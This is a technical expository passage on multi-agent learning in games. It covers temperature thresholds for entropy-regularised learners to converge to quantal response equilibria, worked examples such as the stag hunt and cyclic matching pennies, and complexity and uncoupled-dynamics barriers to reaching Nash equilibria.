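Some games need neither entropy nor prediction. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, study games whose joint gradient field v satisfies

⟨v(x) − v(x′), x − x′⟩ ≤ −λ‖v(x) − v(x′)‖²

for some λ > 0. This condition lies between monotonicity and strong monotonicity, and it allows many equilibria. In such games with unbounded strategy spaces, plain gradient steps converge even with persistent noise. The average squared length of the gradient at step t falls at least as fast as (ln t)/t^(1/3).

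In finite two-player zero-sum games, the left side of the condition is always zero, so the condition holds only in the trivial case where the gradients do not depend on the players' strategies. With an entropy bonus, matching pennies satisfies the condition near its equilibrium, in the coordinates p and q, with λ = τ/(1 + τ²). Without noise, steps smaller than 2λ = 2τ/(1 + τ²) bring the players closer to equilibrium, which matches the limit found earlier.

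Having players update in turn can also replace the entropy bonus. Regret matching is a family of rules in which players choose actions in proportion to how much better those actions would have done in the past. It has no step size or temperature to tune. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that keeps a running total of each action's advantage over the current strategy and resets negative totals to zero. Before choosing, the player adds half of each action's latest advantage to its total as a prediction.

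When the two players alternate, the NashConv of their average strategies falls as 1/T and that of the best iterate as 1/√T. The last iterate converges to a single Nash equilibrium, even if the game has several, but no rate has been proven. Nguyen and colleagues also constructed a game in which the same rule, from the same start, keeps NashConv above a positive constant when both players update at once. Independent learners without a bonus may therefore need to coordinate their turns. On 15 sequential games, the alternating rule usually reached a given exploitability in fewer iterations and less time than the version with a full prediction. Nobody has proved that the full-prediction version converges in general, but it is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess.

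## General-sum games: the temperature needed for convergence

In two-player and network zero-sum games, learners reach the QRE at any positive temperature. In other games, the players' interests can partly coincide, and following the gradients can then push two strategy profiles apart. The entropy bonus pulls the profiles together, but it is guaranteed to outweigh this effect and ensure convergence only if the temperature exceeds the strength of the interaction. A temperature that high usually leaves some exploitability.

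### When the bonus outweighs the interaction

Consider a network of two-player games, as in the previous section, but without the zero-sum condition. A player's payoff is the total from the games with all its neighbours. For neighbours k and l, let the matrix A hold player k's payoffs, with a row for each of k's actions, and let B hold player l's payoffs, with a row for each of l's actions. Take two profiles x and x′, and write dₖ for xₖ − x′ₖ. In the inner product that defines monotonicity, this pair of neighbours contributes

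⟨dₖ, (A + Bᵀ) dₗ⟩ ≤ σ ‖dₖ‖ ‖dₗ‖,

where σ is the largest factor by which A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector, for any pair of neighbours. Hussain and colleagues call σ the intensity of identical interests, because it is large when neighbours gain from the same outcomes.

Summed over all pairs, these contributions are at most ½σg ‖x − x′‖². Here g is the norm of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. It never exceeds the largest number of neighbours that any player has. The bonus contributes −τ Σ ⟨ln xₖ − ln x′ₖ, dₖ⟩, which is at most −τ ‖x − x′‖² because the logarithm has a slope of at least 1 between 0 and 1. If w is the joint gradient field of the regularised game, then

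⟨w(x) − w(x′), x − x′⟩ ≤ −(τ − ½σg) ‖x − x′‖².

The regularised game is therefore strongly monotone when τ > ½σg. Hussain and colleagues proved that continuous-time Q-learning then converges to a unique QRE. Their general condition uses the largest number of neighbours instead of g, and they use g only when every pair plays the same game. The argument above allows g even when pairs play different games.

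They also give a condition for each player separately. A player's influence bound is the most that the payoff of any of its actions can change when one neighbour switches action. Learning converges if every player's temperature exceeds its influence bound times its number of neighbours. This influence threshold lets players with few neighbours use lower temperatures, but it does not depend on whether the players' interests agree or conflict. In matching pennies, one switch by the opponent changes a payoff by 2, so the influence threshold is 2, although any positive temperature is enough for convergence.

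The shared-interest threshold, ½σg, is correctly zero when every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, however large the payoffs. Each pair then has B = −Aᵀ, so A + Bᵀ and σ are zero, and the effects of the two players' gradients on the difference between two profiles cancel exactly. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the resulting uniqueness of the QRE at each stage of a game with several states.

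When a game is close to zero-sum, learning needs only a small entropy bonus to converge. Hussain and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors with small payoffs for ties, where earlier researchers had found chaotic learning. This game's σ is at most 0.05, so a temperature of 0.05 is enough on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. A game devised by Lloyd Shapley, in which a classical learning rule fails to converge, has σ = 2 and needs τ > 2 on the same ring.

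### Neighbours and the number of players

The shape of the network can affect the threshold more than its size does. The table gives the threshold for 101 players when σ = 2 on every edge.

| Network | Most neighbours | g | Threshold, ½σg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Complete | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* that adding players to a ring leaves the threshold unchanged. In the 2024 paper's simulations, the lowest temperature at which learning settled also stayed constant as players were added to rings, but it rose linearly with the number of players in complete networks and more slowly on stars. Part of the rise in complete networks comes only from larger total payoffs, since a player with 100 neighbours collects 100 payoffs.

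*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to random networks, where the threshold depends on the expected number of neighbours. Its condition, τ > σg, is twice as strict as the one above. In its simulations, 200 players converged in sparse networks, whereas earlier work had found that as few as five players could fail to converge at low temperatures when they all affected one another. *DICE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for teams of language-model agents. One of its conditions for a unique equilibrium grows with the number of agents, while a sharper one depends on how strongly the agents actually affect each other.

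*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) shows that standard estimates of this kind are too strict by a factor of two. A change of strategy moves some probability s from one group of actions to another. The curvature of entropy along such a change is at least 4s², and the squared length of the change is at most 2s², so their ratio is at least 2, twice the bound obtained from the slope of the logarithm. Wang also leaves out the part of the interaction that raises all of a player's payoffs equally, since it doesn't affect a softmax. If σ′ is the norm of A + Bᵀ without that part, the shared-interest threshold drops to ¼σ′g.

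The same calculation shows that, in continuous time, the players' total KL divergence from the QRE shrinks at a rate of at least τ − ¼σ′g. In zero-sum networks this is the rate τ from the previous section. In other games the guaranteed rate depends on how far the temperature is above the threshold, and it goes to zero as the temperature falls to the threshold.

### Where the guarantee stops

In a zero-sum game, players can halve exploitability by halving the temperature and waiting longer to converge. In other games, convergence isn't guaranteed below the threshold temperature, so players can't rely on lowering the temperature further to reduce the exploitability of the QRE. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't help, because the threshold and the remaining exploitability scale by the same factor.

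The stag hunt shows how much exploitability can remain. Two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. The influence threshold is 3 and the uncorrected shared-interest threshold is 3.5. At τ = 3, the lowest temperature the influence threshold allows, each hunter hunts stag with probability 0.474 and could gain 0.150 by always hunting hare. This is slightly more than the 0.125 each could gain if both ignored the payoffs and mixed evenly, so learning leaves them more exploitable than not learning.

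Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove convergence for every finite game, whether or not it splits into games between pairs. They study the multiplicative update with finite steps and payoffs between 0 and 1, and they require

τ > 2 Σ |Aᵢ|,

where |Aᵢ| is the number of player i's actions. If also ητ ≤ 1, each step multiplies a bound on the players' possible gain in the regularised game by 1 − η(τ − 2Σ|Aᵢ|). With two players and two actions each, τ must exceed 8. No action can earn more than 1 above another, so the QRE gives every action a probability between 0.469 and 0.531. That says nothing about Nash play, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption keeps the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium.

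Much of this strictness comes from the proof, which bounds the change in a strategy by its number of actions times the largest change in any log-probability. The bound also holds without the number of actions, and removing this factor lowers the threshold to twice the number of players. For two players, the threshold is then 4, which is still too high to be useful. In a random game with three players and twelve actions in total, Sun and colleagues observed linear convergence at τ ≈ 0.1, although their theorem requires τ > 24. They suggest that games with random payoffs may be much easier than the worst case.

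### A coordination game: several equilibria

Suppose two players each choose between two actions and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The influence threshold and the uncorrected shared-interest threshold are both 1. To find the true boundary, let m be the difference between a player's two action probabilities and m′ the same difference for the other player. The first action earns m′ more than the second, so the softmax formula gives

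m = tanh(m′/2τ), m′ = tanh(m/2τ).

Because tanh is increasing, m and m′ must be equal. The slope of tanh is greatest at zero, where it is 1, so m = 0 is the only solution when 1/(2τ) ≤ 1. The QRE is therefore unique for τ ≥ 1/2, which is exactly the boundary Wang's correction gives.

When τ falls below 1/2, the single equilibrium becomes three. The even split is still a QRE, but small deviations that favour the same action for both players now grow at rate 1/2 − τ. The learners move to one of the two new equilibria, where both players favour the same action.

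| τ | Probability of the favoured action | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Setting the temperature below the threshold does no lasting harm here. It is no longer possible to predict which action the learners will settle on, but they still settle on one, and exploitability soon becomes tiny.

### Cyclic matching pennies: one equilibrium that learners leave

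Suppose three players stand in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each wins 1 by showing a different side from the previous player and loses 1 by showing the same side. If everyone plays each side with probability 1/2, nobody can gain by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also a QRE at every temperature. It is the only QRE because each player favours the side that the previous player doesn't, so a lean towards heads would become a lean towards tails after three steps around the circle.

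Let pₖ be the logarithm of player k's odds of heads. Near the even split, heads earns player k about pₖ₋₁ less than tails, so in continuous time

dpₖ/dt = −τpₖ − pₖ₋₁.

The circle has three members, so the natural patterns to try are those in which each player's value is z times the previous player's, with z³ = 1. For such a pattern pₖ₋₁ = pₖ/z, and the eigenvalue is −τ − 1/z. The three cube roots of 1 give

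−τ − 1 and −τ + ½ ± (√3/2)i.

For z = 1, all players deviate from equilibrium in the same direction, and this deviation decays at any temperature. The two complex eigenvalues have real part ½ − τ and correspond to deviations that rotate around the circle. These deviations shrink only if τ > ½. At lower temperatures, the learners spiral away from the equilibrium unless they start in perfect symmetry. In two-player matching pennies, the eigenvalues are −τ ± i, so the spiral shrinks at any positive temperature.

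Convergence is global for every τ > 1/2, because an exact calculation of the inner product, possible with only two actions each, shows that the regularised game is strongly monotone in this range. With finite steps, the multiplicative update at τ = 0.6 is stable near the equilibrium only for step sizes η below about 0.26. In larger circles with an odd number n of players, the boundary is cos(π/n), which is 0.81 for five players and never exceeds 1.

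Low temperatures therefore cause a worse problem here than in the coordination game. The QRE is unique and has zero exploitability, but the learners don't stay there. The game also has no pure equilibrium where they could settle, because with three players and two sides, at least one player always shows the same side as the player before and could gain 2 by switching.

The next table compares the thresholds with the temperatures at which learning actually changes.

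| Game | Influence threshold | Shared-interest threshold | After Wang's corrections | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordination | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (several QRE below) |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3.5 | 0.625 | 0.363 (several QRE below) |
| Cyclic matching pennies | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 (unstable QRE below) |

### Lowering the temperature step by step

The proven thresholds can be several times too high, so players may do better to start at a safe temperature and lower it for as long as learning remains stable. In Hussain and colleagues' procedure, the players first learn at temperatures above a threshold until they reach the QRE. Each player then computes its exact error from its own strategy and temperature. The player with the largest error lowers its temperature by a fixed amount, and everyone learns again. This repeats until play no longer settles, and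 the players keep the last QRE they found. Play counts as settled if no action's probability has varied by more than 0.001 per cent, in relative terms, over the last 500 rounds.

The players still learn independently at each stage, but somebody has to compare their errors and decide who lowers the temperature. In three games with five players each, NashConv fell until play became unstable after roughly 60,000 to 80,000 rounds. Hussain and colleagues also ran the procedure on 500 random games, each with 15 players on a ring, two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 5, and it brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium there too.

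How close the learners can get to a Nash equilibrium depends on the game. One of their test games is a lopsided version of cyclic matching pennies, in which a player earns 1 for choosing the first action when the player before chooses the second, 2 for the reverse, and nothing for matching. With three players, everyone chooses the first action with probability 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalue calculation above shows that the QRE becomes unstable when the temperature falls to τ ≈ 0.356. At that point the probability is still 0.388, and each player could gain 0.063 by deviating. At lower temperatures the QRE is closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the learners no longer converge to it. In this game the limit comes from the learning process, so a sharper proof couldn't remove it.

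### Potential games: a shared function to climb

Learners in the coordination game converge at every temperature because it is a potential game. Such a game has a single function Φ, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. If all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is the potential. Adding τ times the sum of the players' entropies to Φ gives a potential for the regularised game. Each learner then follows the gradient of the same function, so the players can't keep cycling.

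*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proved that continuous-time Q-learning in such games converges to a set of QRE at any positive temperatures, even if they differ between players. The result also covers weighted potential games, in which each player's payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in Φ.

For finite steps, Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, analysed the multiplicative update with all N players moving at once. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the potential between 0 and Φmax. The step size must satisfy

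η ≤ 1 / (2(min{√N, 2Φmax} + τ)).

Each step then raises the regularised potential by at least 1/(2η) times the KL divergence between the old and new profiles, counted in both directions. Because the potential can't rise for ever, the total movement is limited. A player who is far from the softmax response must keep moving at a fixed step size, so the players can't spend many rounds far from a QRE. The number of steps until the average possible gain in the regularised game falls to ε is at most of order

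min{√N, Φmax} Φmax / (τ²ε²).

This is much slower than the exponential convergence in zero-sum games. To reach an exploitability of ε in the original game, the players set τ = ε/(2 ln m), where m is the number of actions each has. With identical interests, Φmax is 1 and the bound becomes Õ(1/ε⁴). Up to logarithmic factors, this bound does not depend on the number of players or actions.

The constants are large. For two players with identical interests and two actions each, the theorem requires about 1.8 million steps for ε = 0.1 and about 17 billion for ε = 0.01. It also bounds only the average exploitability over all steps, not the exploitability of the last iterate. Gradient methods without an entropy bonus need only order 1/ε² steps, but their bound grows in proportion to the numbers of players and actions. The method with an entropy bonus therefore has the better guarantee when there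 are very many actions and ε is not too small.

Cen and colleagues tested the update on random potential games with four players and 20 actions each. At τ = 0.01 the learners approached the QRE faster than at τ = 0.001, but their exploitability in the original game stopped falling early. At τ = 0.001 it fell much lower.

### When the potential has a single peak

A potential game has a unique QRE if its regularised potential is strictly concave in all the players' strategies together. In the coordination game, the threshold for strict concavity is exactly τ = 1/2, the same temperature at which the equilibrium splits. Proofs that rely on concavity need some temperature threshold in finite games, because the unregularised potential is linear in each player's strategy separately and so can be jointly concave only if no player affects another's incentives.

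The temperature is less restricted in games where players choose numbers instead of probabilities. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies players who share a collective benefit and also receive individual rewards, which they may perceive with a bias, such as electricity users with a common emissions target. If the collective benefit and the individual rewards are both concave, adding a strongly concave regulariser with any positive weight gives the potential a single maximum. If the payoffs are also smooth, this maximum is the only equilibrium, and independent gradient play converges to it. The equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is at most proportional to the regulariser's weight, so players can make it as small as they like by reducing the weight.

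Smoothness is essential. In one of their examples two players choose numbers x and y between −100 and 100, and both receive

5 − |x + y| − 0.1(x² + y²).

The best outcome is x = y = 0, which gives a payoff of 5. At x = 4 and y = −4 the payoff is only 1.8, but neither player can improve it alone. Moving x slightly towards zero gains 0.8 per unit on the quadratic penalty but loses 1 per unit on the first term. Players who take turns choosing best responses can therefore stop there. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly maximising a simpler function that lies below the potential. Their method needs a coordinator to pass on aggregate information, so the learners are no longer fully independent.

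### Which equilibrium the temperature selects

When there are several QRE, how the temperature changes over time can determine where the learners end up. In the stag hunt, players with equal temperatures below 0.363 have three QRE, one of them close to always hunting stag. As they raise the temperature, this equilibrium moves towards more random play until, at 0.363, each player hunts stag with probability 0.82. Just above that temperature, it disappears. In the only remaining QRE, each player hunts stag with probability of about 0.02, and the learners move to it. If they then lower the temperature to zero, they follow this equilibrium to always hunting hare, and their payoff has fallen from 3 to 1.5.

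Leonardos and Piliouras showed that the learners end at the risk-dominant equilibrium if even one player raises its temperature enough. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who mixes evenly. A period of high temperature helps when this equilibrium is also the better one for both players. They also proved that, across games, such a period can raise or lower the players' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. If the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome can depend on when and how far each raises its temperature.

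They also simulated a random potential game with ten actions per player from 100 starting points. At low temperature, the learners settled at different local maxima of the potential. Raising the temperature brought them all close to uniform play, and lowering it again led them all to the same maximum, which in this game was the highest.

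## What no independent learner can do in every game

In zero-sum and potential games, simple independent learners reach a QRE at any temperature, but in cyclic matching pennies they fail at low temperatures. Results on the computing time needed to find an equilibrium, and on the information that players lack, show that no rule in certain large classes can succeed in every game.

### Fast learning would solve a hard computing problem

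Suppose independent learners reached a QRE in every two-player game in a number of steps polynomial in 1/τ and the number of actions m. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Set τ = ε/(2 ln m) and run the learners until neither can gain more than ε/2 in the regularised game. The entropy bonus can add at most τ ln m = ε/2 to that gain, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game. Even for ε = 1/m, 1/τ is 2m ln m, so the number of steps is polynomial in m alone. Each step takes about m² multiplications, so one computer that knows both players' payoffs could run both learners and find an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

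Nobody has found such an algorithm. The problem is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, so a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem in the class. PPAD is defined by a problem called End-of-the-Line, in which arrows join 2ⁿ points, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A small program returns the neighbours of any point, and one given point starts a line. That line must end, so another endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. Following the arrows always works but can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every program.

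According to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), finding an equilibrium of a two-player game to within m^(−c) is PPAD-hard for every c > 0, and most researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that the theory of NP-completeness does not apply because a Nash equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Under standard assumptions, finding one is therefore easier than solving an NP-complete problem.

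This hardness extends to quantal equilibria. Milec and colleagues proved it for a one-sided version, in which one player best-responds exactly and the other plays a softmax, by choosing a temperature low enough that any such equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium. They describe the ordinary two-sided QRE as tractable. That is true at high temperatures, but it can't be true for all games and temperatures unless PPAD problems are easy, because a QRE at τ = ε/ln m is also an ε-Nash equilibrium.

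### Hardness at a fixed exploitability

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is still hard for some fixed exploitability ε that doesn't shrink as games grow. His proof relies on a stronger assumption, called PPAD-ETH, that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time in the size of the program. Two-player games then require time of about m^(log m), which is roughly 10³⁰ for 1,000 actions. A known algorithm nearly matches this by trying, for each player, every list of about (log m)/ε² actions, possibly with repeats. It works because every game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over such a list.

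Rubinstein's bound rules out even a learner whose running time grows exponentially in 1/τ. For a fixed ε, the temperature needed is proportional to 1/ln m, so such a learner would finish in time polynomial in m, which the bound excludes. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the bound to shrinking ε, where the required time is about m^((log m)/ε²). With τ = ε/(2 ln m), this grows almost as fast as an exponential of 1/τ². In zero-sum games, by contrast, the number of steps was proportional to 1/τ or 1/τ².

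With more players, even a very poor approximation can be hard to find. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile has an exploitability of at most 1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved that for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes more than polynomial time if PPAD-ETH holds. For two players, the best polynomial-time guarantee they report is an ε of about 0.3095.

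Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when each player has only two actions. Deng and colleagues also describe earlier work on networks of such players, where exploitability is at most 1/2 if everyone mixes evenly, but finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2. A player with two actions can gain at most 0.28τ at a QRE, which is less than 1/2 when τ is below about 1.8. So computing a QRE is PPAD-hard as the number of players grows, at every fixed temperature where the QRE has a better guarantee than uniform play. The fourth premise, that temperature fixes the speed, therefore can't hold for all games unless PPAD is easy.

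### What changed in 2026

These results are conditional, and several mathematical advances in 2026 affect the conditions. Solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check, so they would also be easy to find if P equalled NP. P versus NP was still open as of 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), however, is false. ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI also published a refutation, and Cook (2026) describes a simpler one from late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

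A faster algorithm for 3-SAT could threaten PPAD-ETH, because a formula about as long as the program can express that a point is an endpoint. Deng and colleagues noted in October that the two refutations reduce the exponent only by polylogarithmic factors, which PPAD-ETH already allows. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute PPAD-ETH, the assumption behind the two-player results for constant ε. The PPAD-completeness result for polynomially small ε would still hold, because it doesn't assume PPAD-ETH.

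Golowich's bound also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that a PPAD-complete problem about circuits stays hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed share of the gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture's original form, but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis. If the proof is correct, Golowich's bound depends only on PPAD-ETH, which would strengthen the case for hardness.

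### Payoffs that a learner cannot see

Computational hardness leaves open the possibility that learners converge slowly. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that some kinds of learners fail to converge in some games however long they run. They study rules of the form

dxₖ/dt = Fₖ(x; uₖ),

and their theorem has four premises.

1. The rule is uncoupled. Player k may use everyone's current strategies and its own entire payoff function, but not the payoff functions of the others. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs.
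2. The rule has no memory and no randomness, so the current strategies alone determine the next movement.
3. The rule is smooth, and convergence is robust: near equilibrium, small deviations shrink exponentially. In terms of the rule's Jacobian matrix there, every eigenvalue has a negative real part.
4. The rule must work in every game of a family that contains all games sufficiently close to a particular one. Each game has only one equilibrium, so players don't have to agree on which to play.

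No rule satisfies all four. One of the games in the proof is cyclic matching pennies. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, give a version that makes the hidden information easy to see. Let sₖ be player k's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Up to relabelling and terms that don't affect incentives, player k's payoff is

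sₖ (tₖ − sₖ₋₁),

where tₖ is a small number that is zero in the original game. Player k is willing to mix only if sₖ₋₁ = tₖ. Moving one place around the circle, player k's own equilibrium strategy must be sₖ = tₖ₊₁. This number appears only in the next player's payoffs, which player k can't see.

If tₖ₊₁ varies while the other two numbers stay at zero, player k's equilibrium strategy moves with it and the other players' equilibrium strategies stay at the even split. Player k's payoff function is the same in all these games, so its rule is the same too. The rule must leave each equilibrium in place, so Fₖ must be zero at each of them. Therefore, when the others mix evenly, player k doesn't react to small changes in its own strategy.

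The same is true of each player, so every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, because a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. They can't all have negative real parts, so robust convergence is impossible.

An entropy bonus provides the missing reaction by pulling each player towards the even split. In the last section's calculation for this game, the three eigenvalues add up to −3τ, but two of them have real part ½ − τ, which is still positive when τ is below ½. The bonus also moves the rest point away from the exact Nash equilibrium in most of the nearby games, so the theorem, which concerns exact equilibria, doesn't apply.

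Two-player zero-sum games are easier because a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so nothing corresponds to the hidden tₖ₊₁ in the proof. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point about potential games, where a player's payoffs also carry information about the other players' preferences.

### Memory, random search and forecasts

Giving up the second premise makes convergence possible. Hart and Mas-Colell later combined random experimentation with memory in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. If a game has a pure equilibrium, remembering two periods of play is enough to reach one with probability 1. A player repeats its action if no one changed action between the two periods and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random. Once the players have played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong note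 that remembering only one period is not enough in general.

This kind of search is slow. With ten players and two actions each, the chance of randomly hitting a given profile twice in a row is about one in a million. Some slowness is unavoidable, because players must learn about each other's payoffs from each other's play. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some constant ε, uncoupled learning in games with n players and two actions each can take a number of rounds exponential in n. With two players and m actions, the number is at least some power of m. These bounds don't rely on unproven assumptions, such as those about PPAD, and they apply even to rules with memory and unlimited computing power. They come from how much information players must communicate through their actions, so they also cover learners who see each other's mixed strategies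 to a reasonable number of digits.

Memory also lets players forecast. Suppose that each player tracks the trend in its payoffs and responds to the values it expects γ units of time ahead. Without a bonus, the equation for cyclic matching pennies near the even split becomes

dpₖ/dt = −pₖ₋₁ − γ dpₖ₋₁/dt,

where pₖ is again the logarithm of player k's odds of heads. An eigenvalue λ of the original rule turns into λ/(1 − γλ). The original eigenvalues are −1 and ½ ± (√3/2)i. At γ = 1, all three new ones have real part −½, so players who start nearby converge to the Nash equilibrium at zero temperature, provided that their estimates of the trend keep up.

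Forecasts help here because the unstable eigenvalues are complex, so the players spiral and forecasting damps the spiral. If an eigenvalue is real and positive, the players move directly away from equilibrium, and a forecast based on past play only reinforces the movement. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example with two games that have the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. A forecasting rule can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other, where the original rule has a real positive eigenvalue. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any given mixed equilibrium, adding internal variables to gradient play can produce a rule that stabilises it, but no such rule stabilises the mixed equilibrium in every game.

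Players can also aim for a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. Their actions may depend on a shared signal, and no player gains by departing from the action it recommends. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. They conclude that either the equilibrium concept or the learning process must contain some coordination.

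### Mixed equilibria that players can learn

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which mixed equilibria players can still reach. In their model, a player moves a fraction η of the way from its current strategy to its smoothed best response, which is the softmax if the bonus is entropy. Let J be the matrix that describes how each player's gradient changes with the other players' strategies, and let H describe the curvature of the players' bonuses. Near equilibrium, each eigenvalue λ of H⁻¹J gives an eigenvalue of the update equal to

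1 − η + ηλ/τ.

If λ has a positive real part and τ is below it, this exceeds 1 in magnitude at any step size. The eigenvalues λ always add up to zero, so if one has a negative real part, another has a positive one. The players are therefore safe at low temperatures only if every λ is purely imaginary. Because players don't know what bonuses the others use, So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if every λ is purely imaginary for every possible H.

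If λ = iω, the update is stable when η < 2τ²/(τ² + ω²), so the step size must shrink like τ², as it does in this model of matching pennies. So and Ma prove convergence from nearby starting points, for any smooth, strictly convex regulariser, when a unique Nash equilibrium is surrounded by a region with the same stability property. Players can approach the Nash equilibrium itself at a rate of 1/√T if they lower the temperature as the planned number of steps T grows.

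So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, then for some choice of bonuses its smoothed versions become unstable at low temperatures, whatever the step size. This extends Hart and Mas-Colell's obstacle from exact to approximate equilibria, at least for this family of rules. It doesn't imply that entropy itself is always one of the bonuses that fail.

Their main theorem connects stability to the players' common interests. A mixed equilibrium surrounded by a uniformly stable region must be strategically Pareto optimal, at least for small changes of strategy. This means that no joint change gives every player more than it would get by keeping its equilibrium strategy while the others change theirs. The even split in the coordination game doesn't have this property, because both players gain if they lean towards the same action. The equilibrium of matching pennies does, because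 one player's gain is the other's loss.

Strategic Pareto optimality is necessary but not sufficient for a mixed equilibrium to be stable at low temperatures. In cyclic matching pennies, each player gains by favoring the opposite side from the previous player, which three players on a circle can't all do. The even split is therefore strategically Pareto optimal, but it is unstable at low temperatures. Pure equilibria follow different rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners settle on mutual defection although both would be better off cooperating.

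### When equilibria form a loop

Topology creates a separate obstacle to convergence, even for players who know everyone's payoffs. Suppose the possible starting points fill a disc and the equilibria form its rim. No continuous rule can leave every equilibrium in place and bring the whole disc close to the rim within a fixed number of steps, because that would tear a hole in the disc. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) used topology to show that, in some finite games, any continuous or discrete-time dynamics fail to converge to Nash equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues point out that the game in that proof is degenerate, with a set of mixed equilibria shaped like a circle.

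In November 2026 they found a similar barrier for first-order equilibria that doesn't depend on a degenerate game. In their example, two players with opposite interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is a quadratic function. The first-order equilibria form a loop of six edges plus an isolated point. If the target is the set of approximate first-order equilibria, the barrier persists under small changes to the payoffs, so it covers a set of games with positive volume. It applies to gradient play, extragradient, momentum and changing step sizes.

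The barrier also limits which functions can be used to certify convergence. If a learning rule is continuous and leaves the first-order equilibria in place, no continuous function that is zero exactly at those equilibria can fall at every step from every other profile. The residual from the section on projected gradients is continuous and zero exactly at those equilibria, so a learner may have to let its residual rise before it can fall.

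This strict standard of convergence requires play from every starting point to come close to the equilibria within the same number of steps. A continuous rule can't meet it even in the coordination game with three QRE, because it can't split a connected set of starting points among three separate equilibria in a fixed number of steps. Players who start closer to the even split take longer to leave it, though they still settle from almost every start. This argument doesn't apply to randomised or discontinuous rules, or to rules that converge to one selected equilibrium even when play starts at another.

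### How common the bad games are

Players may rarely meet the games in these proofs. The theorems on computing time are consistent with this because they concern the hardest games of a given size, whose payoffs encode a program for End-of-the-Line, and don't establish what share of games is hard. In the previous section, learners in a random three-player game converged at a temperature far below the proven threshold.

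However, learning can fail across whole regions of games, not just in isolated ones. In cyclic matching pennies at τ = 0.1, the unstable eigenvalues have real part 0.4, and small changes to the payoffs change this number only slightly, so every game close enough to it has the same instability. The theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell doesn't establish how much of the space of all games such regions fill. Players can still run the learners in any particular game and check the certificate, whether or not a general theorem covers that game.

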